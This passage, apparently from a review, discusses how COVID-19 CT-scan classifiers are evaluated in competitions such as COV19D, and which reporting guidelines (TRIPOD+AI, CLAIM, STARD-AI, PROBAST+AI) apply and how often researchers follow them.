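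The COV19D competitions, which began in 2021, compare models on whole CT scans. Morani and Unay's macro F1 of 0.82 comes from the first competition, where the winning team reached about 0.90. It had 1,560 scans for training, 374 for validation and 3,455 for testing. On 3,455 independent scans, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.5 points, so picking the best of many entries inflates the winning score much less than it would on COVID-CT's 203 test images.

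Hiding the test labels doesn't stop a classifier from using shortcuts. If the training and test scans come from the same hospitals, a high score is still an internal result. The 2025 edition of the challenge used scans from four hospitals and medical centres and averaged the macro F1 over them. This prevents a large centre from dominating the score, but it doesn't show how well a classifier would perform on scans from other hospitals.

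A leaderboard ranks whole systems, so it does not show whether a team won because of a better network, more outside data or a larger ensemble. Small gaps between teams still need a paired test, which the organisers can easily run because they have everyone's predictions.

### Reporting rules and whether researchers follow them

For most published classifiers, the reader depends on what the researchers chose to write down. Four recent guidelines bear on this:

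| Guideline | Use | Relevance to comparing classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting prediction models | 27 items, including the source of the data, the sample size and performance with confidence intervals |
| CLAIM (2020, updated 2024) | Reporting AI studies in medical imaging | Asks how researchers divided the data and whether the sets are separate by image, patient or institution |
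| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy | Extends the older STARD checklist to AI, with details of the data and the algorithm |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the quality and risk of bias of prediction models | Updates PROBAST, with separate questions for developing a model and for evaluating it |

The CLAIM question about separate sets is especially useful for COVID-19 classifiers because readers could learn from a one-line answer whether the data were split by slice or by subject.

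Researchers often ignored the older versions of these rules. TRIPOD dates from 2015, but Wynants and colleagues found that most COVID-19 reports did not describe the study population or the model's intended use, and that researchers rarely checked calibration. Andaur Navarro and colleagues judged that only 15 of 152 models had been evaluated appropriately for performance, while 91 of the reports gave too little information to tell. Roberts and colleagues removed 353 of 415 papers in a quality check that, for deep-learning studies, used a few essential items from CLAIM.

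All of these papers, like the MICCAI papers that lacked confidence intervals, appeared before the 2024 and 2025 guidelines. They show that publishing a checklist is not enough to change practice, but they can't show whether the newer guidelines are working better. Journals and conferences could make compliance easier to check by requiring a file with each test patient's anonymous number, true label and model score. With these files for two models tested on the same patients, any reader could recalculate every metric in this section and run the paired tests.
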